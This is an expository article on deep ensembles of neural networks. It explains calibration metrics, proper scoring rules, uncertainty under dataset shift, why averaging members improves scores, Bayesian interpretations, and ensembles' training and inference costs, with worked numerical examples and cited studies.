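# Deep ensembles for calibrated neural networks, their cost, and the single-model alternatives

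## Calibration, dataset shift and how they are measured

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of M neural networks, called members, which share one design but are trained separately from different random starting weights. M is usually small, and Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended five in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Researchers had long known that averaging several models gives more correct answers than using one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, asked whether the averaged probabilities were also a better guide to how much to trust each answer.

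Calibration matters wherever somebody acts on the probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its network cannot confidently predict whether the road ahead is clear. Similarly, a diagnostic system should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Neither safeguard works if the network gives a high probability to a wrong answer.

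An ensemble of five networks takes roughly five times as much computation to train and run as one network, and five times as much storage, so people have looked for a single network that performs as well. Which candidate performs best depends on how the quality of the predicted probabilities is measured and on the test data.

### From logits to a confidence

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

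probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and a network outputs the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum, 11.21, gives probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.66.

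Softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and sum to one, but not that predictions made with a confidence of two thirds are right two thirds of the time. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argues that numbers between 0 and 1 should be called probabilities only if they represent the chance that the prediction is correct.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and the same should hold at every other level. People ask the same of a weather forecaster: over many days with an 80% forecast of rain, it should rain on about four in five. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

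P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. A classifier whose confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident, and one whose confidence falls short of it is underconfident. The same network can be overconfident in its surest predictions and underconfident in its hesitant ones. Valdenegro-Toro treats overconfidence as the worse fault because it gives a false sense of security, and it is the one that Guo and colleagues found in the large networks of 2017.

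Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. One wrong answer at 80% confidence does not show a fault, since one in five such answers should be wrong. This limits how useful calibration is to an individual. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient wants to know how reliable the test result is in her particular case. An average over all patients does not tell her that. Calibration is also separate from accuracy, so a network that is right 60% of the time can be perfectly calibrated even though one that is right 95% of the time is badly calibrated.

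The usual summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into groups (researchers call them bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all predictions. Here is the calculation for ten invented predictions, in groups that each span 0.2:

| Confidences in the group | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Share | Share × gap |
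|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.52 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 0.66, 0.68, 0.72, 0.74 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.00 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the middle group and clearly overconfident in the top one. A reliability diagram shows the same information by plotting accuracy against confidence; perfect calibration gives the diagonal.

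The ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. If the middle and top groups are merged, their opposite errors partly cancel. The merged group has an average confidence of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the ECE drops to 0.06. If each prediction has its own group and the wrong answers were those at 0.48, 0.66 and 0.92, the ECE jumps to 0.35. Using only ten predictions exaggerates the problem, but it persists at realistic sample sizes. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reviews the evidence that binned estimates are biased, are highly sensitive to the number of bins and miss some kinds of miscalibration. The bias also grows when the test set is small, which is a reason for caution over small differences in ECE between two methods.

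### Proper scoring rules

Two other measures need no groups. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, averaged over the test set. In the example with the logits, the NLL is 0.42 if the animal is a cat, 1.42 if it is a dog and 2.32 if it is a fox. Most classifiers are trained to minimise the NLL, which is then called cross-entropy.

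The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the animal is a cat, the score is (1 − 0.66)² + 0.24² + 0.10², or about 0.18. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide by the number of classes, which gives 0.06 for a cat and 0.44 for a fox. With only two classes, many writers count the squared error for just one of them, so scores from different papers may be on different scales. Lower is better for both NLL and the Brier score.

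The NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the true distribution of the outcome, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Suppose that 70% of a set of blurry photographs show a dog and the rest a cat. A forecaster who states 0.7 for dog has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating either 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. Her expected NLL is also lowest at the true value, at 0.61, compared with 0.76 at 0.9 and 0.69 at 0.5. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because it counts only the top class and is therefore the same whether she states 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99.

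ECE is not proper either. Suppose a test set is 70% dogs and 30% cats, and a classifier ignores the picture and gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 every time. It is right 70% of the time at 70% confidence, so its ECE is zero even though it is useless. A classifier that gives 0.9 to the correct animal in nine cases out of ten and to the wrong one in the tenth also has an ECE of zero. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.21 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, report ECE because it is popular and intuitive, but they warn about this flaw. The problem is worst when one class is far more common than the rest, because a classifier that always predicts the common class will then look both accurate and calibrated.

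The proper scoring rules also have weaknesses. NLL penalizes extreme mistakes very heavily. A single prediction that gives the true class a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2, about the same as the total for 87 predictions that give it 0.9. The Brier score is rather insensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare events. Ovadia and colleagues therefore report several measures.

### What the Brier score adds up

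A single score mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. For the Brier score one can separate them exactly:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and how often the event happened when that forecast was made. Despite its name, it is an error, so lower is better. Resolution is how much the event's frequency varies from one forecast to another, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which the forecaster cannot control.

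*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) gives a short proof in two steps. The first groups all cases with the same forecast, so that the squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the group's frequency (reliability) plus the variance of outcomes within the group. The second applies the law of total variance, by which the variance within groups equals the overall variance (uncertainty) minus the variance between groups (resolution). The first step goes back to Sanders in 1963 and the full decomposition to Murphy in 1973, both working on weather forecasts.

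For example, a classifier labels 100 photographs, half of which show dogs. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for 50 photographs, 40 of which show dogs, and 0.1 for the other 50, 10 of which show dogs. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the first group, resolution is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 and reliability is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and the second group has the same values. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

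Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 and every 0.1 with 0.2 reduces reliability to zero and the score to 0.16, while resolution stays the same. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proved that every strictly proper score, including NLL, can be split in the same way, and that forecasts corrected like this score better than any others made from the original forecasts alone. A score below 0.16 requires new information about the photographs. Recalibrating one network improves reliability, whereas adding a second or third network might also improve resolution.

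The uncertainty term of 0.25 is a natural benchmark because it is also the score of someone who forecasts 0.5 for every photograph. A forecaster beats this score only if their resolution exceeds their reliability error. But resolution alone can mislead, because it ignores whether the forecasts favor the right answer. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is certain and wrong every time, which has the highest possible resolution and a reliability error of 1.

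### Dataset shift

All these measures describe a classifier on a particular dataset. Test data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from another source are out-of-distribution. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs.

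Ovadia and colleagues test on two kinds of shift. In one, the input has changed but still belongs to a class the network knows. The standard tests of this kind come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). One of them, ImageNet-C, applies 15 computer-generated corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall under noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and include low-light grain, an out-of-focus lens, frost, fog and heavy JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it has not seen before.

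As fog in the test images thickens, accuracy will fall, and a calibrated network's confidence should fall with it. If a network is right on 95% of the clean images and 60% of the foggy ones, its average confidence should also drop from 95% to about 60%. In practice, calibration usually gets worse as the corruption grows, though by very different amounts for different methods.

In the other kind of test, the inputs belong to none of the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Softmax has no "none of these" option, so the probabilities of the ten classes still add up to one. Since no answer is right, NLL, the Brier score and ECE do not apply. Researchers instead measure how spread out the probabilities are by their entropy, which is minus the sum of each probability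 times its natural logarithm. For ten classes, entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all classes have the same probability. A good classifier should have high entropy on the house numbers and low entropy on clear pictures of the classes it knows.

Artificial image corruptions are convenient because their severity can be increased in steps, but they may not represent the shifts that models meet in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) criticised most earlier work for this in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* and tested on eight datasets with natural shifts instead. Their cases include mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides stained at another laboratory and wildlife photographs from new locations. In several cases the class proportions also change, for instance when a disease is more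 common in the new population, and corrupting a fixed test set does not reproduce this change.

### Ignorance and noise

A probability of one half can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare tossing a coin with being asked whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer the same probability, just as for the coin. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but nothing comparable would do so for the toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data themselves, such as blurred images or labels on which people disagree, and more examples of the same sort do not reduce it.

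An ensemble offers a way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two members each give a photograph 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Suppose instead that one gives 0.99 for cat and the other 0.99 for dog. The average prediction is the same in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69. In the first case each member's own entropy is also 0.69, which suggests that the picture is ambiguous. In the second it is only 0.06, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the members' disagreement, or diversity. A common method takes the entropy of the average as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part.

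The recipe is less precise than it looks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that "reducible" is not sharply defined, because two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely when another is added, and noise that seemed permanent then disappears. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities, and that the difference in entropy can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. It seems safest to treat disagreement between members as a warning sign rather than a measurement of that uncertainty.

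Much of the argument over deep ensembles concerns whether dealing with epistemic uncertainty takes several networks or whether a method that needs less computation is enough. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks and average their predictions. Guo and colleagues keep one network and recalibrate it by temperature scaling, which divides its logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions from one network, each made with a different random set of units switched off. Weight-sharing ensembles combine the members in one network, where they use mostly the same weights. The remaining option is to use the extra computing power for one larger network. Ovadia and colleagues observed in 2019 that the methods that performed best also tended to need the most computation, and they named reducing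 that computation without losing performance under dataset shift as a key research challenge.

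## The case for training several networks and averaging them

Researchers were combining neural networks long before calibration became a concern. Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon published *Neural Network Ensembles* in 1990, when the main aim was to reduce errors. If three classifiers each err on 30% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs on only 21.6%. Real networks tend to fail on the same hard cases, so the gain in practice is smaller. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added a method that works with almost any network and tested the probabilities it produces.

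### The recipe

The recipe begins with the training loss, which should be a proper scoring rule. For classifiers this changes nothing, because most already minimise the NLL. It does change regression, in which a network predicts a number such as a house price. Most regression networks output one number and minimise its squared error, which gives no hint of how far off the number may be. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues have the network output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. They treat the true value y as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and minimise the NLL:

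loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

Predicting a small variance makes any error expensive through the second term, while predicting a large variance raises the first.

The next step, adversarial training, is optional. For each training example x, one works out which way to nudge every input value so that the loss goes up, and moves each value a small distance ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

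The network then trains on both x and x′ with the same label, which should make its predictions change smoothly around the training examples. The recommended ε is 1% of the input's range, or 2.55 for pixel values from 0 to 255. This step improved results on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On house numbers it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. It made no significant difference in regression, and later work on deep ensembles generally leaves it out.

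Each member then trains from its own starting weights and on its own random ordering of the training examples. The members never interact, so M computers can train them at the same time. In classification, the ensemble averages their predicted probabilities.

In regression the average of M normal distributions is a mixture, which can have several peaks. For convenience Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance:

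μ\* = average of μₘ

σ\*² = average of (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*²

The combined variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If three members predict means of 10, 12 and 14 with variances of 1, 1 and 4, the combined mean is 12. The average variance is 2 and the variance of the means is 2.67, so the combined variance is 4.67. The 2 stands for noise in the data and the 2.67 for disagreement between members.

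Every member of a deep ensemble trains on the full dataset, unlike in many older ensembles. In bagging, a standard method for decision trees, each member trains on N examples drawn with replacement from the N in the dataset. The chance that a particular example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as N grows. Each member therefore misses about 37% of the examples. Bagging can still help when a model always reaches the same solution from the same data, because resampling makes the members differ. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different starting weights, and they usually improve with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and Stefan Lee's group had independently found that it reduced accuracy.

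### Why the average scores better

On any input, a member that gives the true class a probability p has an NLL of −log p. This function is convex: a straight line between two points on its curve lies above the curve. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of points, so that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. For members that give the true class the probabilities p₁ to p_M,

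−log((p₁ + … + p_M) / M) ≤ (−log p₁ − … − log p_M) / M

The left side is the ensemble's NLL and the right side is the members' average NLL. The inequality holds for each input separately, so it also holds for any dataset, however far from the training data.

The Brier score is convex too, and here one can calculate the gain exactly. Take one class, and let t be 1 if it is the true class and 0 otherwise. Let pₘ be member m's probability for the class and p̄ the average over members. Then

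pₘ − t = (p̄ − t) + (pₘ − p̄)

Squaring both sides gives a cross term, 2(p̄ − t)(pₘ − p̄). It averages to zero over the members, because their deviations from their own average cancel. What remains is

average of (pₘ − t)² = (p̄ − t)² + average of (pₘ − p̄)²

The members' average Brier score equals the ensemble's Brier score plus the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the classes. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) gives the same result. The equation in its main text has the sign reversed, which would make the ensemble worse than its members, but the derivation in its appendix ends with the right sign.

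Suppose that three members give the true one of two classes the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3:

| | Probability of the true class | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| Member B | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.32 |
| Member C | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.98 |
| Average of the members' scores | | 0.607 | 0.44 |
| Ensemble | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.32 |

The variance is 0.06 for each class, or 0.12 in total, which is the difference between 0.44 and 0.32. It would be the same if the other class were the true one, so one can calculate the Brier gain on an input without knowing the label. The NLL gain, however, depends on the probabilities the members give the true class, and it can be very large. If they gave it 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, their average NLL would be 3.14, but the ensemble's would still be 0.51.

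The guarantee compares the ensemble with its average member, so a single member can still do better, as member A does on this input. Over a whole test set, networks of one design usually have similar scores, so the average member's score is close to that of a single trained network. The guarantee does not cover accuracy. With two classes, if three members give the true class probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.1, two of them are right, but the average is 0.37 and the ensemble is wrong. The guarantee also does not cover the ECE, and researchers dispute whether averaging improves calibration itself.

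The variance formula also shows how quickly the gain levels off. The variance among M independently trained members is, on average, (1 − 1/M) times the variance over all possible random seeds. So two networks give half the Brier improvement of an infinitely large ensemble, five give 80% and ten give 90%.

### Why the average is less confident

An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, because it is the average of their probabilities for a single class, and each member's probability for that class is at most its top probability. The two are equal only when all members have the same top class. If five members are each 99% confident in "cat", so is the ensemble. If three are 99% confident in "cat" and two in "dog", the ensemble's confidence is about 60%.

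Abe and colleagues make this precise by measuring a prediction's uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Like entropy, this measure rises as the probability spreads out. The ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their predictions. In the three-member example, the members' uncertainties are 0.18, 0.48 and 0.42, which average 0.36, and the ensemble's is 0.48. The difference is again 0.12, so averaging raises the uncertainty by exactly as much as it lowers the Brier score.

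Averaging matters most on inputs unlike the training data. On familiar inputs, the members have all learned to fit the same labels and mostly agree. Far from the training data, the labels constrain them less and their predictions diverge. If each member is 99% confident on such inputs but right only 60% of the time, averaging their differing predictions lowers the confidence towards the accuracy. If the members are already calibrated rather than overconfident, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident. Averaging also cannot correct a mistake that all the members share.

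### The first results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of one to ten networks on ImageNet, using Inception, a large image classifier of the time. The Brier scores below are sums over the 1,000 classes:

| Networks | Error rate | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

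Going from one network to two gives more than half of the NLL reduction that ten networks give, and going to five gives 88% of it. The Brier scores closely follow the (1 − 1/M) rule. The drop of 0.023 from one network to two implies a variance over seeds of 0.046. With that variance, the rule predicts a Brier score of 0.280 for five networks and 0.276 for ten. Adding more networks would not bring the score much below 0.271.

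For regression, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used ten small benchmark datasets, including ones on house prices and concrete strength. The networks had a single hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, and the results for Monte Carlo dropout came from the paper that proposed it. The ensemble of five had a lower average NLL than dropout on eight of the ten datasets, though some of these differences were within the margin of error. Dropout had the lower root mean squared error on eight of the ten, again often by small margins. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the ensemble's higher error to its training loss, which depends on the predicted variance as well as the mean.

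Their supplementary results also allow a comparison with a single network that predicts its own variance. The NLLs for seven of the datasets are below. NLL can be negative in regression because a probability density can exceed one.

| Dataset | Monte Carlo dropout | One network with predicted variance | Five such networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
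| Energy | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

A single network achieves all of the ensemble's advantage over dropout on the naval data and more than half of it on the energy data. Much of that advantage therefore comes from the loss function. An ensemble also does poorly without that loss. Five networks trained on squared error, with the spread of their predictions as the only measure of uncertainty, had an NLL of 17.28 on Boston housing. On a dataset of songs and their release years, their 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the true values.

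To test networks on unknown classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then gave them images of letters from NotMNIST, which are the same size. As more predictions were averaged, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on the letters rose much faster than that of Monte Carlo dropout, which remained almost certain about some of them. The same happened with networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. When the researchers mixed digits with letters and kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold, dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, and the ensemble did much better. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and averaging would not reveal this shared mistake.

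Later comparisons have mostly supported the ranking. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rate other methods against deep ensembles. They add that the advantage of ensembles narrows once the members are well calibrated, and that researchers should compare methods using the same amount of compute.

### Measuring diversity

All of these gains require members that differ, so researchers have devised many ways to measure how much they do. Four common measures use only the predictions. For the three members with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they give:

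| Measure | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Share of pairs of members that predict different classes | 0.67 |
| Vote entropy | Entropy of the members' votes, here two against one | 0.64 |
| Variance | Variance of each class's probability over the members, added over classes | 0.12 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy | 0.14 |

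Disagreement and vote entropy depend only on the predicted class, so a member that predicts a class with probability 0.51 counts the same as one that predicts it with 0.99. Variance and Jensen–Shannon divergence use the full probabilities. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy difference commonly used as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg also list measures that compare the networks' internal features, which can differ even if the networks agree on all the training data.

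Making an ensemble's members more diverse does not always improve it. Members that guessed at random, for example, would be diverse but useless. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an exact formula, proved by Danny Wood and colleagues, in which an ensemble's expected cross-entropy loss is a bias term plus a variance term minus a diversity term. More diversity therefore lowers the loss if bias and variance stay the same, but methods that force members apart often change both. The formula applies to ensembles that combine their members by a normalised geometric mean, whereas a deep ensemble uses the ordinary average.

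### Why different seeds give different networks

It is not obvious that changing only the random seed should make the members differ enough for averaging to help, since they share the same design, data and loss and end up about equally accurate. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested an explanation based on the loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the training loss is its height. Training moves downhill from a random starting point, and the landscape has many separate valleys. They hypothesized that each seed leads to a different valley, whereas methods that need less computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout, collect all their predictions from around a single one.

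Comparing the weights is not enough to test this. If one swaps two units in a layer together with their connections, the weights change but the network computes exactly the same function. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions as well. They trained three networks of increasing strength on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet. For each network they compared

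- snapshots from different moments of one training run
- variants of one trained network, made by switching off random units, by moving the weights in random directions, or by sampling weights from a normal distribution fitted to the last part of training
- networks trained from different seeds.

Fort and colleagues found that snapshots from one training run had similar weights and mostly made the same predictions. Networks trained from different seeds had almost unrelated weights and disagreed on many more images. Some variants of a single network also disagreed with the original, but only because they had become less accurate. The researchers therefore divided disagreement by the error rate and plotted it against accuracy. Independently trained networks were both more accurate and more diverse than any of the variants, and the gap widened with harder datasets and stronger networks. Their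 errors were still far from independent, since two networks with 90% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on about 19% of CIFAR-10 images, and the real ones disagreed on fewer.

Unfamiliar images showed the difference most clearly. Fort and colleagues gave house numbers from SVHN to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence among five predictions from each method:

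| Source of the five predictions | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Different seeds | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one network | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution with independent weights | 0.034 |

The divergence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images followed the same pattern, and the gap between networks trained from different seeds and the other methods grew as the corruption became more severe. This fits the finding by Ovadia and colleagues that ensembles hold up best under dataset shift. Sampling around each member of an ensemble improved results further, so variety within valleys of the loss landscape has some value in addition to variety between them.

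A seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Fort and colleagues varied them separately and found that both add diversity, with the starting weights contributing more. The straight line between two trained networks crosses a region of high loss, but other researchers had found that a curved path of low loss connects them, so their valleys are not fully separate. Fort and colleagues followed such a path and found that the predictions changed while accuracy stayed almost constant, so even connected networks can disagree on new inputs.

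These experiments show where the diversity comes from, but researchers dispute whether it is the reason ensembles handle unfamiliar data well, or whether a single larger network would do the same.

### Ensembles as approximate Bayesian averaging

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights. She uses the training data to update it to a posterior, which gives more probability to settings that explain the data well. To predict, she averages over every setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

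p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Most approximations describe the posterior around a single solution.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that a deep ensemble approximates the Bayesian integral over weights, often better than standard Bayesian approximations around one solution. A second setting of the weights adds little to the average if it makes the same predictions as the first, so a small ensemble is more useful when its networks lie in different valleys of the loss. They tested this on a small regression problem, using 200 long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, to get a nearly exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that answer. A standard approximation around one solution was far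 too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it did not help.

Wilson and Izmailov also answered an older objection, which goes back to Thomas Minka, that ensembling differs from Bayesian averaging. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is right and averages over several only because the data have not yet shown which. With enough data, the posterior collapses onto one setting. Some ensembles combine models into something that no single member could represent, and do not collapse. Wilson and Izmailov reply that a deep ensemble trains the same architecture several times, so its members should converge as the data grow, just as the posterior does.

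Hoffmann and Elster (2021) spelled out the assumptions for regression in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*. Training usually penalises large weights, which is mathematically the same as using a normal prior centred on zero. Each trained member then sits at a local peak of the posterior, and the ensemble replaces the whole posterior with M equal spikes at these peaks. The formulas for the combined mean and variance follow directly. Hoffmann and Elster call the approximation crude because the real posterior has some width around each peak. Ignoring this width can seriously understate the epistemic uncertainty. They propose replacing each spike with a narrow normal distribution over the last layer's weights and calculating its width after ordinary training.

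It is less clear whether the members approximate the posterior at all. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) treat training as a search for the best distribution over weights. If two settings of the weights tie for the lowest loss, then every mixture of them does too, and the search has no unique answer. A penalty for moving away from the prior makes the answer unique, and with the right penalty that answer is the Bayesian posterior. Standard ensembles have no such penalty on the distribution as a whole, so Wild and colleagues propose training the members together, with a term that pushes them apart.

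Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reached the opposite conclusion by using the data to choose the prior. With no restrictions, the prior that makes the training data most probable puts all its probability on the settings that fit the data best. These settings fit equally well, so the posterior is identical to the prior, and averaging over networks that have reached the best fit is exact Bayesian averaging. This does not contradict Wild and colleagues, who fix the prior in advance. But Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that a prior chosen from the data in this way may be too strong, since updating does not change it. The argument also applies equally to a single best-fitting network, so it cannot explain why five networks do better than one.

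Abe and colleagues conclude from their measurements that one should not treat ensemble members as true samples from the posterior, though they do not reject the Bayesian reading outright. A real posterior should spread out away from the training data, even among equally noisy inputs. They showed this with a Gaussian process, whose posterior can be computed exactly, by fitting it to 25 points between 0 and 5 and testing it between −5 and 0. They then examined ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The members' predictions varied more on unfamiliar data, but almost all of the difference disappeared when Abe and colleagues compared only inputs on which the members' individual uncertainty was the same on average.

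## What an ensemble costs to train, store and run

Each added member increases the computation and storage an ensemble needs. The delay before an answer arrives and the effort spent on tuning, the search for good training settings, depend on how people organise the work.

### Training, storage and prediction

Ovadia and colleagues list in an appendix the computation and storage their methods need. They write m for the computation or storage of one full network and k for the number of ensemble members or repeated predictions. One network needs m to run on an input and m to store, and an ensemble needs k × m for each. Monte Carlo dropout also needs k × m to run, because the whole network processes the input again for each random set of switched-off units. But it stores only one set of weights, and a computer can regenerate the random sets from a seed. Temperature scaling needs the same computation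 and storage as one network, plus a single pass over the held-out examples to fit the temperature. With 10,000 held-out examples and a million later predictions, that pass adds 1% to the computation.

Ovadia and colleagues use the same formulas for training and prediction. That overstates the cost of training with dropout, which normally draws only one random set of units per example at each step and so costs about as much as ordinary training. With five members or five dropout predictions, the costs relative to one network are:

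| Method | Training | Storage | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One network with temperature scaling | 1, plus a small fit | 1, plus one number | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Dropout loses its advantage if it needs many more predictions than an ensemble has members. Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 dropout predictions per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but used ten ensemble members. Dropout therefore took almost 13 times as much computation per image, and the ensemble still had better Brier scores. The study probably used more dropout predictions than it needed, since its tests showed diminishing returns after about five.

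Applying dropout only before the last layer takes far less computation. Making k predictions takes m + d(k − 1) multiplications, where m is the number for the whole network and d the number for the last layer. In ResNet-50, the network used on ImageNet, the last layer does about 2 million of the roughly 4 billion multiplications, so even 128 predictions take only about 6% more than one. The benefit is also small, with a median Brier score on corrupted ImageNet images of 0.723, compared with 0.733 for one ordinary network and 0.667 for the ensemble.

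ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which take up roughly 100 megabytes, so a five-member ensemble needs about 500 megabytes. Storage is the easiest requirement to reduce. BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix per layer for all members and gives each member two short lists of multipliers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate members need 5 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million. Each input must still go through all five members, so BatchEnsemble does not reduce the computation per prediction.

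### Delay

Suppose one network takes 20 hours to train on one chip. An ensemble of five such networks takes 100 hours on that chip, or 20 hours on five chips. Either way, training uses 100 chip-hours, and the hardware and electricity cost about the same.

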